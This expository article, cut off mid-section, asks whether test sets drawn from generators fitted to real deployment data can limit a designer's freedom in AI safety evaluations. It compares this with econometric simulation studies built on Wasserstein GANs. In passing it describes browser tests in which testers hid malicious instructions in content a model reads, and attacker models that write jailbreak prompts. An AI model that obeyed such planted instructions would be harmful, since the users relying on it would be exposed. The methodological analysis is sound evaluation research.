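# Synthetic test sets fitted to deployment data: do they limit designer discretion in AI safety evaluation?

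## Test sets, unsafe-behaviour rates and the designer's choices

A safety evaluation of a language model needs a set of inputs, the model's responses to them, and a grader, a person or another model that labels whether each response shows a given unsafe behaviour. Developers run such evaluations before they release a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. The result is usually a percentage. It depends heavily on which inputs the designer chose, so it may differ from the chance that the model will misbehave when people use it.

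Designer discretion is the freedom of whoever builds a test to make choices that change its result. This freedom is also a problem for econometricians, who develop statistical methods for economics and compare them on artificial datasets. One remedy they have proposed is to draw the artificial data from a fitted generator, a model trained on real records to produce similar new ones. Designers of safety tests could likewise fit a generator to real conversations. Whether that would help depends on what a test set is supposed to estimate.

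### The rate and the mix

Deployment traffic is the stream of conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model. Write $D(x)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen piece of traffic is the input $x$, and $q(x)$ for the probability that the model's response to $x$ shows a given unsafe behaviour. (It is a probability because the same input can get a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next.) The unsafe-behaviour rate is the average of $q$ over the traffic:

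$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[q(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,q(x)$$

Each behaviour has its own rate for each model, usually given per 100,000 responses. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracks 20 behaviours this way, from sexual content to lying about the output of tools. The rates count responses that the grader flags, so grading errors affect them.

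A test set replaces $D$ with another mix of inputs, $Q$, which gives $\sum_x Q(x)\,q(x)$. The model and $q$ stay the same, so the designer's choice of inputs affects the result only through $Q$.

Suppose a model fails in 5 of every 100,000 ordinary chats and 200 of every 100,000 emotionally charged ones. If 1% of the test set is charged chats, the measured rate is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200, or about 7 per 100,000. If half the test set is charged chats, the rate is about 103 per 100,000. The designer's choice of mix can therefore change the measured rate nearly fifteenfold without anyone falsifying data.

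The mix can also change which of two models looks safer. A second model might fail on 10 per 100,000 ordinary chats and 100 per 100,000 charged ones. It would look worse than the first model on the 1% mix, with about 11 failures per 100,000 chats against 7, but better on the half-and-half mix, with 55 against 103. The order changes when charged chats make up roughly 5% of the test set, and a designer could defend a share above or below that.

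Published figures differ by far more than this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests for harassment, 17.8% of the model's responses to deliberately difficult prompts were unsafe. On prompts representative of recent traffic, the estimate was about 0.056% of conversation turns, some three hundred times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". It also calls the method behind the lower figure experimental and sometimes significantly biased, though only a very large bias could explain a gap of this size.

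Hard prompts inflate different rates by different factors, so dividing them all by one number would not correct them. Williams and colleagues compare the rates they measured for GPT-5.4 after its release with the same model's results on OpenAI's hard prompts. The last column below is the hard-prompt rate divided by the post-release rate.

| Behaviour | After release, per 100,000 responses | Unsafe on hard prompts | Ratio |
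|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | about 60 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | about 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | about 150 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | about 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0% | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.4 produced extremist content at a low rate in ordinary use, but produced none in response to the hard prompts. A set of difficult cases may therefore not include the cases that go wrong in practice.

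### Where test inputs come from

According to Williams and colleagues, developers across the industry test with a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Their own study adds replay as another source, and the designer has different decisions to make with each one.

A designer who writes test inputs by hand decides nearly everything about them, including the topics, the wording and how many prompts each topic gets. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the evaluation group Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) have experts write prompts for situations that real users' questions rarely cover. The white paper also warns that a set made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures, because real users write messily and often leave their intent unclear. Goldfarb, Hall and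 colleagues therefore mix expert prompts with real and synthetic ones. They aim to keep 65% of the set fixed from one evaluation cycle to the next, and they lock that core before each run regardless of the models' results. Locking the core stops a designer from adjusting it after seeing a score, but it doesn't limit the designer's choices when first composing the set.

Adversarial selection starts from a pool of inputs and keeps the ones most likely to lead to unsafe behaviour. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes how the company took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, keeping the 200 in each category whose last user message scored highest on its automatic moderation system. The designer picks the pool, the scoring system and the cut-off. Keeping 2,000 conversations per category instead of 200 would have made the test milder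 and probably lowered the unsafe rate.

Selection can also tilt a comparison between models. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote prompts meant to break the safety training of earlier GPT models. Those earlier models then did worse on the test than the new one, as OpenAI says it expected from the way it obtained the prompts. Some of the new model's lead may be real, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, but the selection rule alone would produce part of it. Designers also replace whole test sets. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing results on its older set, where its recent models scored close to perfect, in favour of a harder one introduced with ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. Replacing a test that no longer separates models is sensible, but it means that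 a published rate can jump when no model has got worse.

Generated inputs come from a language model following instructions. In the multi-turn tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. The older model is not a fitted generator in the sense above, because the experts' instructions determine what the users want and how they pursue it. One suite, on covert influence campaigns, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, so adding or dropping one scenario noticeably changes the result.

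Replay uses real past conversations instead of invented users. The evaluator keeps each conversation fixed up to a user message (the prefix) and has the new model write the next response. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast unsafe-behaviour rates for several GPT-5 models. Most forecasts were fairly accurate, but some were far off. The designer still chooses which period, product and users the conversations come from, but no longer decides what those users ask.

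The system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and the grading standard also affect the measured rate of unsafe behaviour, and a generator fitted to deployment data would leave both choices to the designer. On one fixed set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response 5.3% of the time with no system prompt and 0.5% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively to see more kinds of failure.

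### Stress tests answer a different question

Designers have a good reason to use hard prompts. A random sample of 1,000 chats from the first model's traffic in the example above, where 1% are charged, would contain 0.07 failures on average and has a 93% chance of containing none. Someone who wants to know whether and how the model can fail would learn almost nothing from that sample, but a good deal from 1,000 charged chats. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise presents replay as the better guide to the range of problems likely in ordinary traffic, and targeted tests as the better way to test for rare but severe failures.

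Stress-test results can be misread as estimates of how often harm occurs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety work on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, warns against presenting an attack success rate as the rate at which harm occurs naturally.

An attack success rate depends on how hard the attacker tried and on what the evaluator counts. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, professional testers hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read, with 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (29 of 1,100), but 9.1% of scenarios had at least one successful attempt (10 of 110). Neither figure estimates how often a user's browser session will go wrong, because nobody knows how many real sessions contain such an attack.

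### The same problem in statistics

A Monte Carlo study compares statistical methods on artificial data whose true answer is known. The researcher specifies a process that produces data, draws many datasets from it, applies each method to every dataset and checks how far the answers are from the truth. The methods are often estimators, rules that estimate an unknown quantity from data. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average answer over many datasets and the truth. Its variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

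A test set is also an estimator of $r$. With 100,000 chats drawn at random from the first model's true traffic, the measured rate will centre on 7 per 100,000, with a typical error of about 2.6. With 100,000 drawn from the half-and-half mix, it will centre on 103 per 100,000, with a typical scatter of about 10 and a bias of about 96. A larger test set reduces the scatter but not the bias.

Econometricians depend on Monte Carlo studies because they mostly want to know causes. In a study of a job-training course, for example, each person has two potential earnings, one with the course and one without. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them. Researchers often want this average only for the people who took the course, which is called the average treatment effect for the treated. Real data never show both earnings for the same person, so Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2020)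 point out in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* that real datasets cannot serve directly as benchmarks for methods that estimate such effects. In artificial data, the researcher can generate both earnings and compute the true effect.

Many of these methods use the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics takes the course, to compare people who took the course with similar people who did not. This comparison is impossible where the score is 0 or 1, because one of the two groups is then empty.

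*Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) lists full control over the data-generating process as one of the main advantages of simulation, because researchers can try virtually any scenario. That control also makes readers suspicious. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial that includes a review of published work, found 97 simulation studies that generated data from a parametric model (a formula with adjustable numbers) and three that resampled existing data. A single study used anywhere from 1 to about 42 billion data-generating processes. Athey and colleagues complain that researchers often choose smooth distributions with little dependence between variables, and that readers do not always take success on such data as a sign of success on real data.

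The obvious way to remove the choice is the bootstrap, which makes new datasets by drawing records at random from an existing one, putting each record back after the draw. Every record is real, but the bootstrap cannot produce a record that the original lacks, and a large sample repeats the same people many times. Athey and colleagues rejected it for this reason. Every copy of a person has the same characteristics and the same treatment, so the propensity score in the artificial population is always 0 or 1. Replay has a milder version of the limitation, since it can only test a model on what users have already typed.

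A fitted generator is meant to avoid this by producing new records that follow the pattern of the real ones. Athey and colleagues claim only that tying simulations to real data can "at least partly" answer the suspicion that researchers pick designs to favour their own methods. The proposal raises two questions for safety evaluation. The first is how much freedom designers lose if test inputs must come from a generator fitted to real conversations, since someone still chooses the conversations and the generator. The second is whether the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is accurate. Even if nobody deliberately skewed the generator, it could produce too few charged chats, and the measured rate would then be too low.

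## Simulation studies drawn from generators fitted to real data

A researcher who proposes a new estimator usually also designs the artificial data used to compare it with older ones, and the design can determine which estimator performs best. If simulated earnings rise in a straight line with age and schooling, an estimator built on linear regression will do well. If earnings level off at forty, or a third of the people earn nothing, it may do badly. A researcher could defend either design, and readers see only the designs that the paper reports.

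Research on prediction partly avoids this problem because, as Athey and colleagues point out, public datasets let everyone try to predict the same held-back records. Research on causal effects has no such shared benchmark, so researchers design their own simulation for each paper, often without the features that make economic data hard to work with, such as earnings that are zero for many people and have a long tail among the rest.

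Athey and colleagues intend fitted generators for developers of new methods, who have to convince sceptical readers, and for applied researchers with a single dataset, who want to know which existing method to trust on data like theirs. They later published the work in the *Journal of Econometrics*, but the results below come from their July 2020 preprint and, in some cases, from earlier drafts, which fitted generators to the same data and got somewhat different answers.

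### Why not resample?

The bootstrap's repeated records push propensity scores to 0 or 1 and also interfere with particular estimators. Nearest-neighbour matching, for example, compares each trainee with the most similar people who did not train, and in a resampled dataset several of those people may be copies of the same person. Yet the bootstrap would pass a simple check of realism, since it reproduces the means and standard deviations of the original data. Athey and colleagues therefore call it "only limited comfort" that their own generator also matches those figures.

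Kernel density estimation, the conventional alternative in econometrics, places a small probability distribution around each real record and draws new records from those distributions. This produces simulated people who aren't in the original data, but it works poorly with many variables or with hard limits, such as earnings that can't be negative. It also tends to smooth away sharp features of the data.

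Some earlier simulations based only part of their design on real data. Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens fitted equations with linear and squared terms to the same job-training records that Athey and colleagues use, with a separate equation for whether a person earned anything. The researcher still has to choose the form of the equations. Alejandro Schuler and colleagues kept the real characteristics and treatments, chose a treatment effect, and generated only the outcomes. Athey and colleagues object that this procedure gives everyone's outcome the same amount of random variation. It can also have the same problem with propensity scores as the bootstrap.

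### How a Wasserstein GAN works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that a researcher trains against each other. The generator $g$ turns random noise $Z$ into an artificial record:

$$\tilde{X} = g(Z;\theta_g)$$

Here $\theta_g$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Athey and colleagues give a simple example with one variable, where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve and the generator adds a number to it, $g(z;\theta_g)=z+\theta_g$. The output is a bell curve centred on $\theta_g$, and training on data with the same spread moves $\theta_g$ to the average of the real data. A neural network has thousands of parameters, but it is also trained by small changes that bring its output closer to the data.

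The method needs a way to measure how close generated records are to real ones. In the original GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given record is real. Training adjusts the generator to raise that probability for generated records. This often fails when the discriminator becomes too accurate too early. If it already separates every generated record from every real one, a slightly better generator doesn't change its estimates, so they provide no guidance on how to improve the generator.

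The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. For two distributions $P$ and $P'$ it is

$$W(P,P')=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\gamma}\,\|X-Y\|$$

where each $\gamma$ is a plan for moving probability from one distribution to the other, like earth from one pile to another. The distance is the average haul under the cheapest plan. Suppose all real people earn $10,000 and all generated people earn $13,000. The distance is 3, in thousands. If the generated people earn $11,000 instead, the distance falls to 1. A perfect discriminator would separate real from generated people in both cases and register no improvement.

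Searching over all such plans is impractical, so a Wasserstein GAN uses an equivalent formula:

$$W(P,P')=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P'}[f(X)]\Big\}$$

The function $f$, called the critic, is a network that gives each record a score. It is trained to make the gap between the average scores of real and generated records as large as possible. The Lipschitz constraint, $\|f\|_L\le 1$, prevents the scores of two records from differing by more than the distance between the records. In the earnings example, the critic $f(x)=-x$ gives real people −10 and generated people −13, a gap of 3, which is the correct distance. Without the constraint, $f(x)=-1000x$ would give a gap of 3,000, and there would be no maximum.

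The first Wasserstein GANs enforced the constraint by clipping, which forces every weight in the critic into a narrow range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, traced many cases of poor output and failed training to clipping, and replaced it with a penalty on the critic's slope. Athey and colleagues write the penalty as

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\|\nabla f(\hat{X}_i)\|-1\big)\Big]^2,\qquad \hat{X}_i=\epsilon_iX_i+(1-\epsilon_i)\tilde{X}_i$$

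Each $\hat{X}_i$ is a random point on the line between a real record and a generated one, $m$ is the number of such points, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of 0.8 adds no penalty, and a slope of 3 adds a penalty of $4\lambda$. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) had proposed this one-sided form to replace one that also penalized slopes below 1. It reported steadier training and less sensitivity to $\lambda$, which is useful here because the researcher has to choose $\lambda$.

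Training alternates between the two networks. The researcher takes a batch of real records, generates an equal number of artificial ones, and updates the critic several times (eight in the February 2020 draft) to widen the gap between their scores. The researcher then makes one small update to the generator to narrow the gap, and repeats the cycle until the parameters settle.

Researchers can simulate a treatment with a conditional GAN, in which both networks receive an extra piece of information, such as whether a person took the course. The generator produces a record to match that information, and the critic scores the record and the information together. A researcher can then build a dataset in stages and generate two different outcomes for the same person.

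### The job-training data

Athey and colleagues try the method on records from a job-training programme that assigned people to training at random. Robert LaLonde put the data together in 1986 to see whether standard methods could recover the experiment's result without its control group. Three samples compare the same 185 trainees with different groups: the 260 experimental controls, people from the Current Population Survey (CPS), or people from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). Each record holds eight characteristics (age, years of education, lack of a degree, marital status, two indicators for ethnicity, and earnings in 1974 and 1975) and the outcome, earnings in 1978.

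| Group | People | Mean age | Married | Earnings 1975, $000 | Earnings 1978, $000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 185 | 26 | 19% | 1.53 | 6.35 |
| Experimental controls | 260 | 25 | 15% | 1.27 | 4.55 |
| CPS comparison group | 15,992 | 33 | 71% | 13.65 | 14.85 |
| PSID comparison group | 2,490 | 35 | 87% | 19.06 | 21.55 |

In the experiment, trainees earned about $1,800 more than controls. They earned $15,200 less than the PSID group, because that group was older, mostly married and already earning over ten times as much before the course began. An estimator has to correct for such differences. The estimators in an earlier draft gave effects from $650 to $2,350 on the real CPS sample, excluding the uncorrected difference. Comparing these estimates with the experimental result can't show which estimator is best, because one dataset gives only one error per estimator and nobody can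 tell how much of that error is due to chance.

Athey and colleagues first train a conditional generator to produce the eight characteristics given whether a person is a trainee. Trainees make up only 1.1% of the CPS sample, so they put equal numbers of trainees and comparison people in each training batch. They then train two generators for 1978 earnings given the eight characteristics, one for trainees and one for comparison people, and apply both to every artificial person. This gives a population of one million people whose earnings are known both with and without the training. The true effect on the treated is the average difference between these two earnings among the artificial trainees. Researchers can draw as many samples as they want from this population. Athey and colleagues draw 2,000, each with the same numbers of trainees and comparison people as the real sample, and run every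 estimator on each one.

Two features of this construction favour the estimators. First, both earnings figures depend only on the eight recorded characteristics and on noise, so nothing unrecorded can influence both who trains and what they earn. All the estimators except the uncorrected difference rely on this condition, which is not guaranteed in real programmes. Second, the generator also supplies the "true" effect against which the estimators are scored. In the CPS version, the trainees' earnings without the course come from a network fitted to comparison people, few of whom resemble a trainee, so the "true" effect depends on the generator's output where it had the least relevant data.

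### Thirteen estimators

The study compares thirteen estimators, including the uncorrected difference in means as a baseline. Nine of them combine one of three approaches with one of three kinds of model. The approaches are predicting what each trainee would have earned without the course, weighting the comparison people so that they resemble trainees, and doing both. The models are linear and logit regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. The remaining three estimators are a matching method, residual balancing, and causal forests, which adapt random forests to estimate treatment effects.

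Estimators that both predict and weight are called doubly robust. In a standard form,

$$\hat{\tau}=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{\text{trainees}}\big(Y_i-\hat{\mu}(X_i)\big)-\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{\text{others}}\frac{\hat{e}(X_i)}{1-\hat{e}(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat{\mu}(X_i)\big)$$

where $N_1$ is the number of trainees, $Y_i$ a person's earnings, $\hat{\mu}(X_i)$ their predicted earnings without the course and $\hat{e}(X_i)$ their estimated propensity score. Suppose the predictions are $500 too low for people like the trainees. The first sum then overstates the effect by $500. The same shortfall shows up among comparison people who resemble trainees, and because the weights emphasise exactly those people, the second sum subtracts it again. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are right, the second sum averages out near zero. The estimate therefore survives an error in one part so long as the other part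 is right. Athey and colleagues also drop anyone with an estimated score above 0.95, since a comparison person with a score of 0.95 already counts 19 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

They rank the estimators by root-mean-squared error, in thousands of dollars. No estimator led in all three samples. In the simulated experiment, where randomisation leaves little to correct, the uncorrected difference in means had the lowest error, at 0.49. (The preprint's text attributes that figure to residual balancing, but its table lists it under the difference in means.) With the CPS comparison group, the difference in means had an error of 11.12. Weighting with a logit model did best there at 0.51, followed by the linear doubly robust estimator at 0.53 and the random-forest one at 0.54. Predicting earnings with a linear regression alone gave 2.14.

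Athey and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a method for their own setting. They recommend a doubly robust estimator built on random forests or neural networks to anyone who wants a single estimator for every setting. These estimators were not always the best, but they were never far behind, and most of the others did very badly in at least one setting.

An earlier draft also reports how often each estimator's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. In the CPS version, the linear doubly robust estimator's interval contained it in 94% of samples, and the matching estimator's in 11%. The matching estimator's root-mean-squared error, 0.78, was not far from that of several other estimators, so a researcher who looked only at average error would have missed how unreliable its intervals were.

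### How closely the generated data match

Athey and colleagues compare the histograms, correlations and conditional distributions of the generated and real data, and the two look much alike in all of them. In one fairly demanding comparison, 1978 earnings in the CPS group are distributed very differently for people who earned nothing in 1974 and people who earned something, and the generator reproduces both distributions.

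They also measure the Wasserstein distance between real and generated records, and compare it with the distance for records drawn from a multivariate normal distribution (a many-variable bell curve) with the same means and correlations as the data. For the experimental controls, the distance is 1,606 for the GAN and 4,972 for the multivariate normal. The GAN is clearly closer to the real data, but the multivariate normal is a weak baseline because it produces negative earnings and values such as 0.4 for whether a person is married.

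The size of these numbers suggests that the calculation used earnings in dollars. If so, the other variables barely affect the distance. Changing a person from Hispanic to non-Hispanic would move the record by about 1, while changing their earnings by $1,000 would move it by 1,000.

Generated data can have a good overall distance from the real data and still underrepresent a small group. In the summary tables, 11% of the real experimental controls are Hispanic (28 of 260 people), compared with 3% of the generated ones (equivalent to about 8 of 260). The generator in the February 2020 draft produced 10%, so the data did not make this shortfall unavoidable. The shortfall may barely distort an average effect over everyone. But if some failure happened only to Hispanic people, its rate in an otherwise accurate simulation would be roughly a quarter of the real one.

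Trainees' 1978 earnings also vary too little in the generated data. Their standard deviation is 5.49, compared with 7.87 in the real data, so the variance is about half as large. The real standard deviation exceeds the mean of 6.35 and nobody earns less than zero, which implies a long tail of high earners. The generator probably produces too few of them.

This makes the simulated experiment too easy. In the real experiment, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.67. Changing only 7.87 to 5.49 in the usual formula lowers it to about 0.53. The simulation's root-mean-squared error for the same estimator was 0.49, so a researcher who used the simulation to plan a study would expect about a quarter less error than the real data imply.

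Other checks in an earlier draft support the same conclusion for one comparison group but not for another. When tested on people it was not fitted to, a linear model explains 57% of the variance in 1978 earnings in the real PSID group and 75% in the generated one. It explains 47% in the real CPS group and 49% in the generated one. Earnings are thus noticeably easier to predict in the generated PSID group than in the real one, which probably makes any estimator that relies on prediction look better than it would on the real data.

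A generator can also reproduce chance imbalances in the data it is fitted to. The experiment assigned people at random, but by chance 83% of the controls lacked a degree, compared with 71% of the trainees. A generator that models characteristics separately for the two groups builds this imbalance into the artificial population, and so into every sample drawn from it. In the earlier draft's simulated experiment, the difference in means had a bias of 0.27, or $270, although it is unbiased in a real randomised experiment.

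Later work supports checking more than general realism. Xu (2026) found in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* that synthetic data could support accurate predictions and still distort treatment effects. One weighting estimator had a bias of −0.10 under a GAN-based simulator and −0.003 under a simulator based on a language model, compared with a benchmark of −0.001.

### How much freedom the researcher keeps

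With a fitted generator, the researcher no longer specifies how earnings depend on age or how many people earn nothing, but has to make other decisions instead. Users of ds-wgan, the software package that accompanies the study, load a dataset, declare a type for each variable and set the training parameters before fitting anything. They also decide which variables to generate from which others, and when the result looks good enough.

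A researcher can even make the generator depart from the data deliberately. Athey and colleagues show how to add a penalty that makes the generator's output fit a theory, such as that average earnings never fall with age. They demonstrate it on the CPS data, where the real pattern is very different. Economists often have good reasons for such restrictions, but each one is a design choice of the kind researchers made before they fitted generators to data.

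The designer also chooses the network's layout. Athey and colleagues did not tune it to each sample. They argue that the precise layout makes little difference with data like these if the network is big enough and well protected against overfitting. When they changed the layer sizes, they judged the results not overly sensitive. Yet in the CPS version, with the same source data, the error of the linear outcome model, which predicts earnings by linear regression alone, fell from 2.14 to 0.70, enough to make a very poor estimator look mediocre.

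They also refitted the generator to random fractions of the CPS sample, from 20% upward, while keeping the simulated samples at full size. They expected less training data to give a smoother generator. The table shows root-mean-squared errors for some of the estimators.

| Estimator | 20% of the data | 50% | 80% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 10.17 | 10.09 | 10.41 | 10.55 | 11.12 |
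| Linear outcome model | 1.87 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 2.14 |
| Logit weighting | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 1.37 | 0.51 |
| Residual balancing | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust, linear | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Doubly robust, random forests | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Doubly robust, neural networks | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Causal forest | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

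The errors show no trend with the amount of data. The linear outcome model had the lowest error of all thirteen estimators in two of the nine fits (at 40% and 50%), and the highest apart from the baseline in five. With 2,000 draws per fit, sampling error would change these figures by only a few per cent. Most of the variation must come from differences between the fitted generators, either because they were trained on different people or because training ended at different parameter values.

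If the experiment's answer is right, the difference in means has an error of about 10.3 on the real CPS sample. Across the nine fits, its error ranges from 9.9 to 11.1, so the generators reproduce this large error roughly correctly. But that range spans about 1.2, which is more than the serious estimators differ from each other in most of the fits.

An earlier draft repeated the CPS analysis over ten samples. The linear outcome model's root-mean-squared error averaged 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.40 between repetitions. This instability seems to come mainly from the model's bias, which varied widely between fitted generators (a standard deviation of 0.61), while its scatter hardly varied (0.02). The random-forest doubly robust estimator's root-mean-squared error averaged 0.45 and varied by only 0.05.

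The drafts show the same instability in the simulated experiment. In one earlier draft, causal forests had the lowest error, at 0.59, and the difference in means had 0.65. In the July preprint, the difference in means had the lowest error, at 0.49. That estimator has no settings to adjust, so its error must have fallen because the artificial population changed.

How far a fitted generator limits a self-interested researcher therefore depends on what the researcher wants to show. Someone with a stake in the linear outcome model could fit the generator to half the CPS data, report that the model beat twelve other estimators, and truthfully say that the simulation was based on real records. It would be much harder to make the flexible doubly robust estimators look bad, because in all nine fits the random-forest and neural-network versions came within 0.15 of the lowest error, and causal forests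 came within 0.07. Athey and colleagues' advice about the safest choice holds up across their refits, but the ranking of estimators in any one fit does not. Readers can see this only because Athey and colleagues published the refits.

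## Tests of whether data-based simulations pick the right method

When Athey and colleagues refitted their generator, different estimators came first, and the simulations alone could not show which would do best on real data. Testing whether such simulations pick the right estimator requires a setting where the tester knows the best one beforehand. To find it, the tester runs every estimator on many samples from the setting and records which has the smallest error. The tester then takes one sample at a time, builds a simulation from it as a researcher would, and checks whether the same estimator comes first in the simulation.

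Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, ran this kind of test on two simulation designs that economists had recommended for choosing a method for the data at hand. Both are simpler than a neural generator. Using them to choose an estimator was often worse than choosing at random when the aim was to find the least biased one, but much better when the aim was the smallest mean squared error.

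### The placebo and structured designs

Martin Huber and colleagues proposed the placebo design in 2013. The researcher first estimates, from the full dataset, how people's characteristics predict who gets the treatment. The researcher then draws people at random, with replacement, from the untreated group only, keeps their real characteristics and outcomes, and labels some of them as treated:

$$D_i=1\quad\text{if}\quad \pi+\lambda X_i\hat{\phi}+\epsilon_i>0$$

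Here $X_i$ stands for a person's characteristics, $\hat{\phi}$ for the estimated weights on them and $\epsilon_i$ for random noise. The number $\pi$ sets the share of people who get the label, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the label depends on their characteristics. Nobody in this dataset received treatment, so the true effect is zero and any nonzero estimate is an error.

In the structured design, which Matias Busso and colleagues used in 2014, the researcher specifies a distribution for each variable, estimates its parameters from the real data and draws entirely new people. In Advani and colleagues' version for the job-training data, the computer creates fixed numbers of trainees and comparison people and draws whether each of them worked in two earlier years. It draws their earnings in those years from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. It then draws education,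 age, marital status and ethnicity, each from a regression on the variables already drawn. It generates 1978 earnings from one linear regression for trainees and another for comparison people, adding bell-curve noise. It replaces any value outside the range of the real data with the nearest value inside that range.

Advani and colleagues call their ordering of the variables arbitrary. Researchers could also pick different distributions or regressions, so the structured design leaves them a good deal of freedom. The placebo design leaves them less, mainly in choosing $\pi$, $\lambda$ and the model that predicts treatment.

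Huber and colleagues argued that a simulation based on a real dataset is valid at least for that dataset. Busso and colleagues likewise suggested that researchers run a small simulation tailored to their own data before choosing a method.

### When the simulated winner is the real winner

Advani and colleagues begin with two normally distributed estimators. Estimator $j$ has bias $b_j$ and, in samples of $n$ people, variance $\sigma_j^2/n$, so its mean squared error is $b_j^2+\sigma_j^2/n$. A simulation computes the same sum from the estimators' biases and variances in the simulated data, and the researcher picks the estimator with the smaller total. If neither estimator is biased, in reality or in the simulation, the pick is right whenever the simulation ranks the two variances correctly, even if it gets their sizes wrong.

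A simulation is more likely to pick the wrong estimator when it misses a bias. Suppose estimator A is unbiased with a standard error of $700, and estimator B has a standard error of $600 but also a bias that the simulation does not reproduce. The simulation will pick B, but A is actually better if B's bias exceeds $\sqrt{700^2-600^2}$, or about $360. With four times as many people, the standard errors halve and the threshold falls to about $180, so a larger sample makes the same missed bias more likely to lead to the wrong choice.

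Advani and colleagues conclude that a simulation is guaranteed to pick the better estimator only if it reproduces the biases and the order of the variances. Even that is not quite enough when the biases are not zero, because weighing bias against variance requires knowing their sizes as well as their order.

Their first example shows how easily the order of the variances can go wrong. Training adds the same amount to everyone's earnings, and earnings otherwise follow a straight line in people's characteristics. A linear regression is therefore unbiased, and so is a weighting estimator. The one complication is that earnings with training have $c$ times the variance of earnings without it. Apart from a common factor, the estimators' variances are

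$$V_{\text{weighting}}=c+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e}{1-e}\right],\qquad V_{\text{regression}}=\frac{c\,\mathbb{E}[(1-e)^2]+\mathbb{E}[e(1-e)]}{(\mathbb{E}[1-e])^2}$$

where $e$ is the propensity score and the averages run over the trainees. If half the trainees have a score of 0.2 and half a score of 0.8, these come to $c+2.125$ and $1.36c+0.64$.

| Variance ratio $c$ | Weighting | Regression | Better estimator |
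|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | Regression |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | Regression |
| 6 | 8.1 | 8.8 | Weighting |

The weighting estimator counts every trainee equally but puts heavy weights on comparison people with high scores. Regression avoids the heavy weights but counts some trainees more than others. This unequal counting does more harm as the spread of the trainees' earnings grows, and in this example weighting becomes the better choice once $c$ passes about 4.1.

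A placebo simulation takes everyone's earnings from the untreated group, so $c$ is always 1 in the simulation and regression ranks first whatever the trainees' earnings look like. A structured simulation produces the same error if its designer gives both groups the same spread.

Advani and colleagues checked this on 1,000 artificial samples of 1,000 people each, running each design 1,000 times on every sample. With equal variances, the placebo design chose the better estimator for 97.6% of the samples and the structured design for 100%. With unequal variances, the figures were only 1.9% and 3.0%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Running the simulations for longer would not have helped in that case, because the designs were wrong in the same direction nearly every time, and a researcher would have seen the worse estimator win clearly and consistently.

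In a second example, the effect of training varies with people's characteristics, which biases a regression that assumes one effect for everyone. The placebo design sets the effect to zero for everyone, so the bias disappears from the simulation. The placebo design chose the right method 2.3% of the time, and a structured design built on the same mistaken regression did so 0.2% of the time. Advani and colleagues constructed both examples to break the designs, so the percentages show how badly the designs can fail, not how common such failures are.

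### Results on the job-training data

For a more realistic test, Advani and colleagues returned to the job-training records that Athey and colleagues also use. They treated 185 trainees and 7,660 people from the CPS comparison group as a complete population, and drew 1,000 samples from it, each with 100 trainees and 1,900 comparison people. They ran seven estimators on every sample, including linear regression, weighting, a doubly robust method and three kinds of matching. Taking the experimental estimate of $1,794 as the truth, they computed how biased and variable each estimator was across the samples. They then applied both simulation designs to each sample and recorded which estimator performed best.

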